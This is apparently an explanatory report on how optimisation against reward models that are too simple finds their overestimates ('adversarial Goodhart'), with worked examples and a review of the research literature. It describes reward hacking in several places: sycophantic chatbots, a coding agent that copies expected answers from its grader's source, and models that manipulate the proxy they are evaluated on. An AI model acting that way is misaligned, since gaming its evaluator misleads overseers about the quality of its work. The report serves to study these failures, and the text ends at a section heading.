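# Adversarial Goodhart: how optimisers exploit reward models that are too simple

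## Reward models, Goodhart's law and the meaning of "adversarial"

A reward model is a program trained to score an AI system's outputs roughly as people would. Developers use the scores to improve the system, either by selecting high-scoring outputs or by changing the system so that it produces more of them. This works as long as the high-scoring outputs are also good. A reward model that is simpler than people's preferences will score some outputs wrongly, and a search for high scores tends to find outputs whose scores are too high. Some writers call this failure "adversarial Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, though others object that no adversary is involved.

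For example, a couple looking for a flat want a home in which they will live well, which depends on light, noise, neighbours, the walk to work and much else that they could not list in full. A flat's true utility is how good it is by their own standards. Their letting agent cannot measure that and needs a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for it. Floor area is a crude proxy. A more careful agent shows the couple pairs of flats, notes which one they prefer in each pair, and fits a formula to their choices. This formula is a reward model, which is a proxy learned from data.

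Suppose the formula uses only floor area and rent, and predicts the couple's choices well. The agent's software, which is the optimiser, then searches fifty thousand listings for the highest score. It returns a disused warehouse that is enormous, nearly free and windowless. The couple never compared a warehouse with anything, and the formula has no term for windows. Warehouses are a blind spot of this reward model, meaning a set of outputs that it scores far above their true utility.

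The parts are the same with language models, except that the outputs are texts and the formula is a large neural network. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such failures, attributes blind spots to compressing truthfulness, tone, safety and other qualities into one number, which lets very different outputs receive the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may score alike, and the fabricated argument is usually easier to produce.

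### How developers train a reward model

Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling answers from it and rating them with the reward model. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

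The preferences usually come as comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. A single comparison cannot show which of these differences led to the choice.

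To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Some people are more consistent than others, and some versions of the formula allow for this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the score difference by a noise scale. With a noise scale of two, a two-point lead gives 73% instead of 88%.

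Training infers the scores from the recorded choices by adjusting the network until the formula makes those choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the actual choice. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13, and the correction is correspondingly stronger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

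In this formula, adding ten points to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. The loss contains no term for outputs that nobody compared, and the network scores those by extending whatever pattern fitted the comparisons.

A reward model is a sophisticated network, and it is "too simple" only relative to the true utility. As Liu and colleagues describe, developers commonly build one by replacing the final layer of a trained language model with a layer that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, that number is a weighted sum of the features that the language model extracts from the text. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 of these features.

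People's choices are also an imperfect guide to what they want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes this mismatch from the one between the reward model and the choices. Its example is a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Even a perfect model of the raters' choices would have rewarded the hand for that, so a richer reward model helps only with the mismatch between the model and the choices.

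### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest optimiser. The policy, meaning the language model whose outputs the reward model scores, writes n answers to the same prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the kept answer outscores a fresh answer from the same policy at most n/(n+1) of the time, or 80% for n = 4 and 99.9% for n = 1,000. These scores come from the reward model, so the bound implies nothing about true utility.

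Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats many times, each round starting from the updated policy. A common algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update to keep training stable. Over many updates, reinforcement learning can reach answers that the original policy would almost never have written. Best-of-n would rarely find these answers because it only chooses among those the original policy writes.

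KL divergence, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the optimised policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. To calculate it, take an output of the optimised policy, divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and take the natural logarithm; then average over many outputs. Two identical policies have a KL divergence of 0. For best-of-n the standard formula is

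KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Researchers long treated this as an equality. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound, and that the gap can be large. Take a policy with only two possible outputs, each with probability one half. However large n becomes, best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, a KL divergence of log 2 or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to come up twice among the n draws, as with long texts.

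Aouad and colleagues treat KL divergence as a budget that limits optimisation pressure on the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, so KL divergence is a good measure of pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing methods.

Developers also build KL divergence into the training objective by maximising the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the output's reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With τ = 0.5, if one output scores two points above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 55. The factor is the same whether the two points come from a better answer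 or from an error in the reward model. If enough of the gain comes from errors, further increases in the proxy lower the true utility, which is overoptimisation.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The common version is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why the measure fails. The AI alignment theorist Scott Garrabrant proposed four mechanisms in 2017, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) developed them further.

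- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. The flat with the best score is probably good, but not as good as its score.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The warehouse is an example.
- Causal: somebody raises the proxy by a route that does not affect the goal. A teacher who alters the grades improves the grades and teaches nobody anything.
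- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, causes the breakdown. A landlord who finds out the letting agent's formula and counts the cellar as floor area is doing this.

Manheim and Garrabrant classify the overly simple proxy as a form of extremal Goodhart, which they call model insufficiency. They define it as a case where the metric is based on a learned relationship that is approximately accurate in the region the data came from, and selection moves the system out of that region until the relationship no longer holds. The proxy may be too simple because there were too few observations or because someone preferred a simpler measure. In either case, a sufficiently accurate estimator could exist, and the error comes from the particular estimator people built.

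Their machine-learning example is a low-degree polynomial that underfits. Someone leaves out the higher-order terms because they are small wherever there are data, and selection then moves to where they are large. Suppose, for illustration, that the true utility is x − 0.02x³ and all the data lie between x = 0 and x = 2. A proxy that drops the cubic term and scores each output as x is off by only 0.02 at x = 1 and 0.16 at x = 2, which is easy to overlook. True utility peaks near x = 4 and then falls. At x = 10 the proxy is 10 and the true utility is −10. An optimiser that can reach x = 10 will go there because the proxy keeps rising.

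The other form of extremal Goodhart is a change in regime, in which the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit. A richer model could in principle have fitted the cubic term from the same data, but no model of ordinary gauge readings would predict what the gauge does in a storm.

Krakovna and Kumar (2019) draw the line differently in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*. They count the gap between the true objective and the best proxy within a chosen class of models as regressional, and reserve "model insufficiency" for proxies that don't account for something that matters, such as whether a robot breaks a vase while crossing a room. They were unsure of this boundary, and noted that a poor choice of model class could deviate systematically and produce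 extremal effects.

A result in Gao and colleagues' paper supports the extremal reading for cases where true utility falls. If the proxy is the sum of true utility and independent noise, both normally distributed, then expected true utility always rises with the proxy, though more slowly. When utility and noise have equal variance, it rises by half a point for each extra point of proxy. This kind of noise therefore can't explain a fall in expected true utility. The error of a too-simple model, by contrast, depends on the output in a regular way that an optimiser can exploit.

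### The dispute over "adversarial"

By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent, but a reward model can fail from being too simple without one. One of their adversarial subcategories, the cobra effect, comes close to reward-model training. It is named after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In the non-causal form of the effect, whoever does the measuring gives an agent an incentive to raise the measure, the agent selects hard for it, and extremal Goodhart follows. Reinforcement learning on a reward model fits this description if the policy counts as an agent with goals. Best-of-n does not fit it on any reading, because it only scores a list of samples and picks the highest.

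The ambiguity comes from how the categories were defined. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the adversarial variant is very broad, and that its definition refers to agents while those of the regressional and extremal variants are statistical. Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, "adversarial" describes who made the proxy fail, while the other three labels describe how it fails. Krakovna and Kumar had the same difficulty classifying the variant, since an adversary can exploit any difference between proxy and goal, whatever its source.

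Later authors have used "adversarial" in both a narrow and a wide sense. Gao and colleagues, who optimised language models against learned proxies in 2022, reserve it for a policy that "actively manipulates the proxy". They attributed the fall they measured in true utility mainly to extremal Goodhart. They did not expect adversarial effects because their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that were. Wang and colleagues now describe large models as able to reason about how they are being evaluated, so it is no longer safe to assume that models do not manipulate the proxy.

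In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) use the wide sense, in which Goodhart's law is adversarial whenever "an optimizer actively exploits the gap between proxy and true objective", even if no separate agent is present. One of their examples is a chatbot that has learned from human feedback to agree with people, and they regard the training signal itself as the adversary. Another is a coding agent that reads the source code of the program checking its work and copies out the expected answers. The coding agent would also meet, or nearly meet, Gao and colleagues' narrow sense, although the recordings of this behaviour come from a benchmark that prompted agents to cheat, so they are evidence of ability more than of inclination. The chatbot would not qualify under the narrow sense, because it need not know that a reward model exists.

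A search can also, arguably, produce its own adversaries. If the space of candidates is large and varied enough, some candidates will themselves be strategies for defeating the measure, and a strong search may select one even though nobody put it there. This is a more plausible concern for policies that plan over many steps and have access to the tools that evaluate them than for single paragraphs of text, which have little capacity to scheme.

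The plainest objection to the wide sense comes from John Maxwell's *The Goodhart Game* (2019), which criticises the analogy between Goodhart's law and adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker designs to make a classifier fail. Maxwell points out that in the Goodhart case the AI selects an input to maximise something and may happen to select one that it handles badly, but nobody is trying to find such an input. He thinks the two cases have little in common beyond classification error, though he allows that attackers and optimisers may both push a model away from the inputs on which it performs well.

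Maxwell is right about the difference in intent between an attacker and an optimiser, and it matters. An attacker looks for errors of any kind, while an optimiser finds only those that raise the score. Best-of-n also can't hold back until a test is over, as an attacker might. Keeping a measure secret can stop a landlord from gaming it, but not an optimiser that needs only the scores.

But a search can pick out errors without aiming at them. The top-scoring output in a large batch is either excellent or overrated, and the more outputs the search examines, the more chances an overrated one has to come first. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) interprets the research on reward hacking in the same way, arguing that the gap between proxy and true quality widens under optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. The couple's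 formula had the same flaw whether a cunning landlord or a sorting routine put the warehouse at the top of their list.

From here on, "adversarial" means that a search finds a reward model's overestimates as reliably as an opponent would. It does not imply intent. This report uses Manheim and Garrabrant's term, "model insufficiency", for the underlying mechanism. A policy that knowingly manipulates its evaluator is a separate case.

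## Why a simple model learns the broad trend and misses the detail

The couple's formula failed on the warehouse because it had no term for windows. Ten thousand more pairs of ordinary flats would have made its estimate of the value of floor area more precise, but would not have added that term. Statisticians separate the error caused by a missing term from the error caused by too little data and the error caused by the training procedure, and more data fixes only the second.

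### Three sources of error

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, set out the standard version of this split. Let L(f) be the average loss of a model f over all the cases it will meet, and compare four models. The ideal model has the lowest L of any function whatever. The best in class has the lowest L among the functions that the chosen type of model can express, such as all weighted sums of floor area and rent. The best on the sample comes from the same class and has the lowest loss on the data that developers actually collected. The trained model is what the training run produces. The trained model's excess loss over the ideal is the sum of three differences:

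L(trained) − L(ideal) = [L(trained) − L(best on sample)] + [L(best on sample) − L(best in class)] + [L(best in class) − L(ideal)]

The first bracket is the optimisation error, the second the estimation error and the third the approximation error. Suppose, for illustration, that the ideal loss is 0.40 because people are inconsistent, and that the best model in the class has a loss of 0.47, the model that best fits the sample 0.50 and the trained model 0.52. The trained model's excess over the ideal loss is then 0.12, of which 0.02 comes from optimisation, 0.03 from estimation and 0.07 from approximation. Ten times as much data would shrink the estimation error to roughly 0.003 but would not change the approximation error.

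The estimation and approximation errors are never negative, but the optimisation error can be, because a model whose training stops early sometimes does better on new cases than the exact best fit to the sample. Maier and colleagues incorrectly describe all three terms as zero or more.

A model that is too simple has a large approximation error. More data cannot reduce this error, because the best model in the class does not depend on the sample. A larger sample can only bring the trained model closer to that best model. Even the estimation error may not vanish with more data, because a larger sample more closely resembles the distribution it came from, which may differ from the distribution of outputs the model will later score. Maier and colleagues count this mismatch as part of the estimation error, and more data of the same kind does not remove it.

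### How common outputs determine the fit

Training searches a limited class of models for the one with the lowest average loss, in which each kind of output is weighted by its share of the data. Suppose a reward model gets one comparison in ten thousand badly wrong, scoring the preferred answer ten points below the other. The loss on that comparison is about 10, which adds 0.001 to the average. Correcting the mistake means changing a parameter that also affects the scores of ordinary outputs. Training makes the change only if it lowers the average loss, and when the mistake is rare, the gain from correcting it is usually too small to offset the added loss on ordinary outputs.

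The curve from the previous section, with true utility equal to x − 0.02x³, shows this. For data spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 2, the straight line with the smallest average squared error is 0.93x + 0.03. Its typical error is 0.018, so it would look accurate on fresh data from the same range. At x = 10, however, the line gives a score of 9.3, while the true utility is −10.

One might hope that a few examples from the neglected region would put this right. Suppose that a small share of the training data does lie at x = 10, and fit the line again:

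| Share of the data at x = 10 | Slope of the best line | Its score at x = 10 (true utility −10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 9.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.88 | 8.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.51 | 5.5 |
| 1 in 100 | −0.59 | −4.4 |

When the exception makes up one in ten thousand examples, the line still gives it the highest score. At one in a hundred, the line slopes downwards and gives the exception a low score. But true utility rises between 0 and 2, so the line now ranks the ordinary outputs backwards. No straight line can rank both the exception and the ordinary outputs correctly. These figures depend only on each output's share of the data, so a billion examples would give the same table as a million. Adding a cubic term would remove the error entirely.

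Squared error gives large mistakes extra weight. The loss that developers use for reward models grows only in proportion to the size of a large mistake, so a rare one has even less influence than it would under squared error.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove a corresponding result for direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. DPO trains the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, and the policy's probabilities imply a score for every answer. When the policy class is too limited to express the true scores, DPO finds the implied scores whose predicted choices come closest to people's actual choice probabilities, weighting each pair of answers by how often it occurs in the data.

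In their example, three answers have true scores of 2, 3 and 1, but the policy can express only scores very close to the form a, −a and 0. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. The first truly leads the third by one point, so the fit sets a close to 1. The learned scores are then about 1, −1 and 0, which puts the best answer last. If the data contained equal numbers of all three comparisons, a would be about −0.43, which would put the best answer first but swap the other two. Some error is unavoidable because the policy can express so few combinations of scores, and the mix of comparisons determines which error occurs.

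All of this happens even with unlimited data and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Gopalan and colleagues present the failure as a defect of DPO that a separate reward model avoids. But their projection argument relies only on the loss and a restricted model class, so it applies equally to a reward model that cannot express the true scores.

### Why large networks can behave like simple ones

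A modern reward model has billions of adjustable numbers, compared with two for a straight line. Maier and colleagues note that sufficiently large networks can approximate a broad range of functions as closely as one likes, although strictly only in the limit of infinite size. The approximation error of a large reward model may therefore be small, but training may still not find the detailed function that the network could express.

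Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network with six layers of 256 units on 200 evenly spaced points from a curve that was the sum of ten sine waves. The slowest wave completed 5 cycles between 0 and 1, and the fastest completed 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, both when all the waves had the same height and when height rose with frequency from 0.1 to 1, so that the fast waves accounted for most of the initial error. Small random changes to the trained weights also damaged the fast waves far more than the slow ones, which suggests that fine detail depends on precise combinations of many weights.

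This tendency, called spectral bias, is often useful. When Rahaman and colleagues added rapidly varying noise to a task with handwritten digits, the network performed best on held-out images early in training, before it began to fit the noise. Stopping training at that point gives developers a better model. But a real exception that covers a small region also looks like rapid variation, so stopping early keeps the network from learning the exception as well as the noise.

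Networks learn fine detail even more slowly where data are rare. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) proved that, for very wide two-layer networks whose inputs lie on a circle, the time needed to learn a wave is proportional to the square of its frequency and inversely proportional to the density of data where the data are thinnest. By that formula, a pattern five times finer than another, in a region with a hundredth of the data, takes 2,500 times as long to learn. In one of their demonstrations, the network needed 40 passes through the data to learn even the slow wave in the sparse region, and by then it had fitted most of the fast wave in the dense region. No single stopping time suits both regions, because training long enough to learn the rare cases also lets the network fit the noise in the common ones.

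It is uncertain how far these results carry over to language, although the order in which frequencies are learned is better established than the speed. For inputs in d dimensions, the experiments by Basri and colleagues suggest that learning time grows with the dth power of frequency, which would make learning high frequencies impractically slow for text. But Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on an intricately shaped surface of lower dimension, as text probably does.

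Spectral bias concerns the shape of the function a network learns, and a related bias affects which features of the input it uses. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images by placing one picture above another. One class paired a handwritten zero with a car and the other paired a handwritten one with a lorry, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. They trained four standard types of image network on 50,000 of these images, then tested them with either the digits or the vehicles scrambled. Scrambling the vehicles made no difference to the networks' outputs, while scrambling the digits reduced the networks to guessing. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the other networks had ignored a useful feature.

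In a second experiment, the simple feature predicted the class 95% of the time, while each of several complex features predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy on new data. Networks trained with the simple feature as well relied on it exclusively and reached about 95%. They still classified at least 98% of their training examples correctly, so the problem was hard to detect from training accuracy.

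The same networks found the perfect solution when the simple feature was absent, so neither the model class nor the amount of data explains this failure. Maier and colleagues point to underspecification, in which far more functions fit a finite sample than fit the world it came from, and a bias towards simple functions affects which one training finds. Shah and colleagues designed their datasets to expose the bias, and they only conjecture that it is as extreme elsewhere, since real features rarely divide so neatly into simple and complex.

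### Shortcuts in reward models

In reward models, this is usually called shortcut learning. *DynaCF* (2026) describes it as reliance on correlations that predict well in the training data but do not match the intended task. It lists response length, formatting, markers of confidence and template-like phrases among the typical cues. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) adds tone and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Detecting these cues in a text is much easier than checking a proof.

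*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) measured how much one such model relied on style. The researchers trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, on a public preference dataset. They tested it on RM-Bench, which contains pairs of good and bad answers, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The reward model chose the good answer 87.6% of the time when that answer had the richer style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and only 42.4% when the bad answer had the richer style. Random guessing would score 50%.

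Wang, Donoway and Murfet then estimated how each training pair affected these results, reweighted the pairs, and trained the model again. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points to 56.6% in the hard condition, but fell by 14.0 points in the easy condition and by 1.5 points when styles matched. Style now distorted the model's judgements much less, though the matched condition shows that the model had not become better at judging content. The network and the set of pairs were unchanged, so the original bias did not come from a limit on what the network could express. The weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in versions with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, so much of the problem evidently lies in the data. However, they chose the weights using RM-Bench itself, and accuracy on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points.

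In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why more data would not have helped. They divide the features of an answer into core features, which determine people's preferences, and spurious ones, which do not. For policies whose implied scores are weighted sums of features, they show that preference training gives weight to spurious features even with unlimited data. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) write the two mechanisms as conditions on the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer. Either the average difference in a spurious feature is not zero, so the feature predicts the winner directly, or differences in spurious features correlate with differences in core features and so gain some of their predictive power. Both conditions are properties of the distribution and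 do not depend on the sample size.

The theory implicitly requires a mismatch between the model's formula and the way people choose, which is approximation error again. If a Bradley-Terry model contained the exact rule behind people's choices, it would, with unlimited data, give every irrelevant feature a weight of zero. When a model still relies on an irrelevant feature however much data it gets, that feature is filling in for detail that the formula cannot express.

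*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post, describes a small test of the theory. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to choose between two hotels based on information about each. In the training data, features that matter, such as ratings, were correlated with irrelevant ones, such as street numbers. When the researchers removed or reversed that correlation, the model chose badly. It did much better when its training included ties, which are pairs of equally good options that differ only in irrelevant features. The ties were chosen to break the correlation, and the theory gives no reason to expect the same benefit from more comparisons of the original kind.

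### Proxies that leave out whole features

The straight line used the same variable as the true utility but simplified its form, whereas the couple's formula left variables out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth calls a proxy that leaves variables out a subset proxy, and treats it separately from one that keeps all the variables but combines them too simply.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the main theoretical treatment. It models the state of the world as a list of L attributes, all of which people value. True utility rises with each attribute, and so does a cost function that represents limited resources. A state is feasible only if its cost stays within a limit. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The proxy rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest, and an optimiser moves through feasible states until the proxy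 is as high as possible.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy is the sum of only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. For illustration, suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so true utility is 16. As the optimiser shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, true utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are 5 and the proxy is 10. But the optimiser continues until the proxy peaks at 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and diversity and well-being at zero. True utility is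 then also 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources without affecting the proxy. Spending those resources on an attribute the proxy includes would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final. Diversity and well-being fall because they use attention that could go to attributes the proxy rewards.

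A second theorem gives two conditions under which ending at the minimum is a disaster. The first is compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. The second is that at least one neglected attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes true utility below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if compactness fails, this result does not hold for some incomplete proxy.

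Diminishing returns make compactness plausible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. Under some technical assumptions, compactness holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. In the recommender example, the first units of attention moved to revenue are worth more than the diversity they displace, but later units are worth less. The optimiser keeps moving attention anyway because the proxy counts revenue and leaves out diversity.

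### Are the theorem's conditions plausible?

Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for the second, because it is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak a condition because it does not imply that optimisation does any harm in a given case. It holds in Neth's example, which has two goods, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither good can fall below zero. An optimiser that pursues only happiness ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. From a start of 3 and 3, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. From a start of 2 and 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25, because beauty can fall only to zero, which limits the loss. The theorem covers such cases only by assuming that the minimum is low enough. Likewise, in the recommender example, optimising the incomplete proxy would have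 raised the total if it had started below 14.1.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. Neth takes the same two goods and applies a function that squeezes their sum between 0 and 1. The new utility ranks all the states the same way, and the optimiser still ends in the same corner, but compactness fails, so the theorem no longer applies. Compactness is therefore a poor explanation of why proxies fail, since it can depend on how utility is scaled even when the ranking of outcomes is unchanged.

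Neth's replacement, called Actual Balance, requires that some neglected feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Together with the first theorem, this implies that full optimisation leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition needs only a ranking of states and is easy to check against examples. It holds if the couple's present flat has windows and they would rather stay there than move to any windowless property, whatever its size and rent. It fails, as it should, for the start at 2 and 2 in Neth's example.

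Actual Balance is therefore the better condition, and it is plausible wherever a proxy omits something that people could not do without. It still relies on the first theorem, whose assumptions need as much scrutiny when the proxy is a reward model for text. The proof assumes that every neglected attribute uses resources the optimiser can spend elsewhere, because the optimiser gains nothing by removing an attribute that uses none. Some qualities of an answer do compete for resources. Checking a claim takes effort and space that could go into more confident prose, and a short answer cannot include every qualification. Other qualities support each other, since whatever makes an answer clearly organised often makes it accurate too.

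A neural reward model also takes the whole answer as input, so it is more likely to give a quality too little weight than none at all. In the recommender example, a proxy that counts diversity and well-being at half their true weight leads to a total of 19.0 out of a possible 20. The total falls to 15.5 at a tenth of their true weight, and to 14.1 when both are omitted. Moderate underweighting does little harm in this example, though the result depends on the shape of the resource limit.

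The remaining assumption is that optimisation runs to completion. The theorems describe where the process ends. As Neth points out, they imply nothing about how soon true utility starts to fall. Best-of-n with a few dozen samples, or reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty, may stop while the proxy and the true utility are still rising together.

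## How optimisation finds the errors

How far a search can go before true utility starts to fall depends on where the reward model's errors are and how soon the search reaches them. An example small enough to calculate in full shows both.

### A hundred actions

Suppose an agent must choose one of 100 actions, numbered 1 to 100. The true utility of each action from 1 to 97 equals its number, and the true utility of actions 98, 99 and 100 is 0. The proxy is the straight line with the smallest average squared error over all 100 actions.

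The slope of that line is the covariance of x and true utility divided by the variance of x, or 689.2/833.3 = 0.83. The line passes through the average x, 50.5, and the average true utility, 47.5, so action x scores about 0.83x + 5.8. The correlation between score and true utility is also 0.83.

Of the 4,950 pairs of actions, three are ties because the last three actions are all worth 0. The line correctly orders all 97 × 96 / 2 = 4,656 pairs among the first 97 actions, but wrongly orders the 291 pairs that set one of the last three actions against one of the first 97. Excluding ties, its accuracy is 4,656 out of 4,947, or 94%. Yet it gives its highest score, 88.5, to action 100, which is worth 0.

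Suppose best-of-n draws from the 100 actions with equal probability, allowing repeats. It then keeps the highest-numbered action it draws. If any draw lands on the last three actions, the kept action is worth 0. The chance that none does is 0.97ⁿ, and the kept action is then the largest of n draws from 1 to 97, with an average value close to 97n/(n + 1) + 0.5. Expected true utility is the product of this chance and this average.

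| n | Average proxy score | Chance of avoiding actions 98 to 100 | Average value if avoided | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 | 97.0% | 49.0 | 47.5 |
| 5 | 75.1 | 85.9% | 81.3 | 69.8 |
| 16 | 84.0 | 61.4% | 91.8 | 56.4 |
| 64 | 87.6 | 14.2% | 96.0 | 13.7 |

Each extra draw multiplies the chance of avoiding the bad actions by 0.97, a 3% loss. The benefit shrinks with each draw. Going from one draw to two raises the average value of a good outcome by 33%, from four to five by 4.1%, and from five to six by only 2.8%, which is less than the 3% loss. True utility therefore peaks at n = 5. From n = 23 onwards, best-of-n does worse than a single random draw, although the proxy score is still rising.

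The problem is approximation error, since a straight line cannot rise to 97 and then drop. Missing data is not the cause, because the fit included the three worthless actions and gave them the same weight as the others.

### Average error and error at the top

Training picks the model with the lowest average error over the data. Optimisation then relies on that model for the outputs it scores highest. In the example, the line's root-mean-square error is 5.5 points on the 97 ordinary actions and 88 points on the last three. A search for high scores moves steadily from the ordinary actions to the last three.

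Liu and colleagues describe the same effect in RLHF. A learned reward can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made, but optimisation concentrates on outputs where it is much too high. The policy also changes as it learns, so it may come to favour outputs that were rare or absent in those comparisons.

Under best-of-n, the reward model overestimates the true utility of the kept outputs by at most √n × ε on average, where ε is its root-mean-square error over the starting policy's outputs. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw, so the average squared error over the kept outputs is at most nε², and the average overestimate is at most the square root of that. With ε = 0.1, the average overestimate is at most 0.1 for a single draw but could reach 1 for the best of 100.

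That limit is pessimistic for most reward models, but no limit that holds for every reward model can be much lower. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in the worst case best-of-n loses at least about 0.17 × √n × ε in true utility, so the loss also grows with √n. The proof relies on an output with a starting probability of at least 3/n, which n draws will include at least 95% of the time. Low average error therefore guarantees less as a search examines more outputs.

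Ranking accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how a proxy will behave. Suppose each of the 100 actions is worth its number, and a proxy ranks the bottom 50 in reverse order but everything else correctly. It gets 1,225 pairs wrong, so it is only 75% accurate, but its top choice is still the best action. The straight-line proxy was 94% accurate but chose a worthless action.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, criticise ranking accuracy for treating every wrong ranking as equally harmful. They built versions of the metric that account for how much harm a mistake does during reinforcement learning. Across three families of language model, these versions usually predicted performance after RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

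Some errors do no harm, however large they are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every output's true reward. Even if every score were a thousand points too high, best-of-n would select the same outputs as it would using the true reward.

### Why ordinary noise only shrinks the gains

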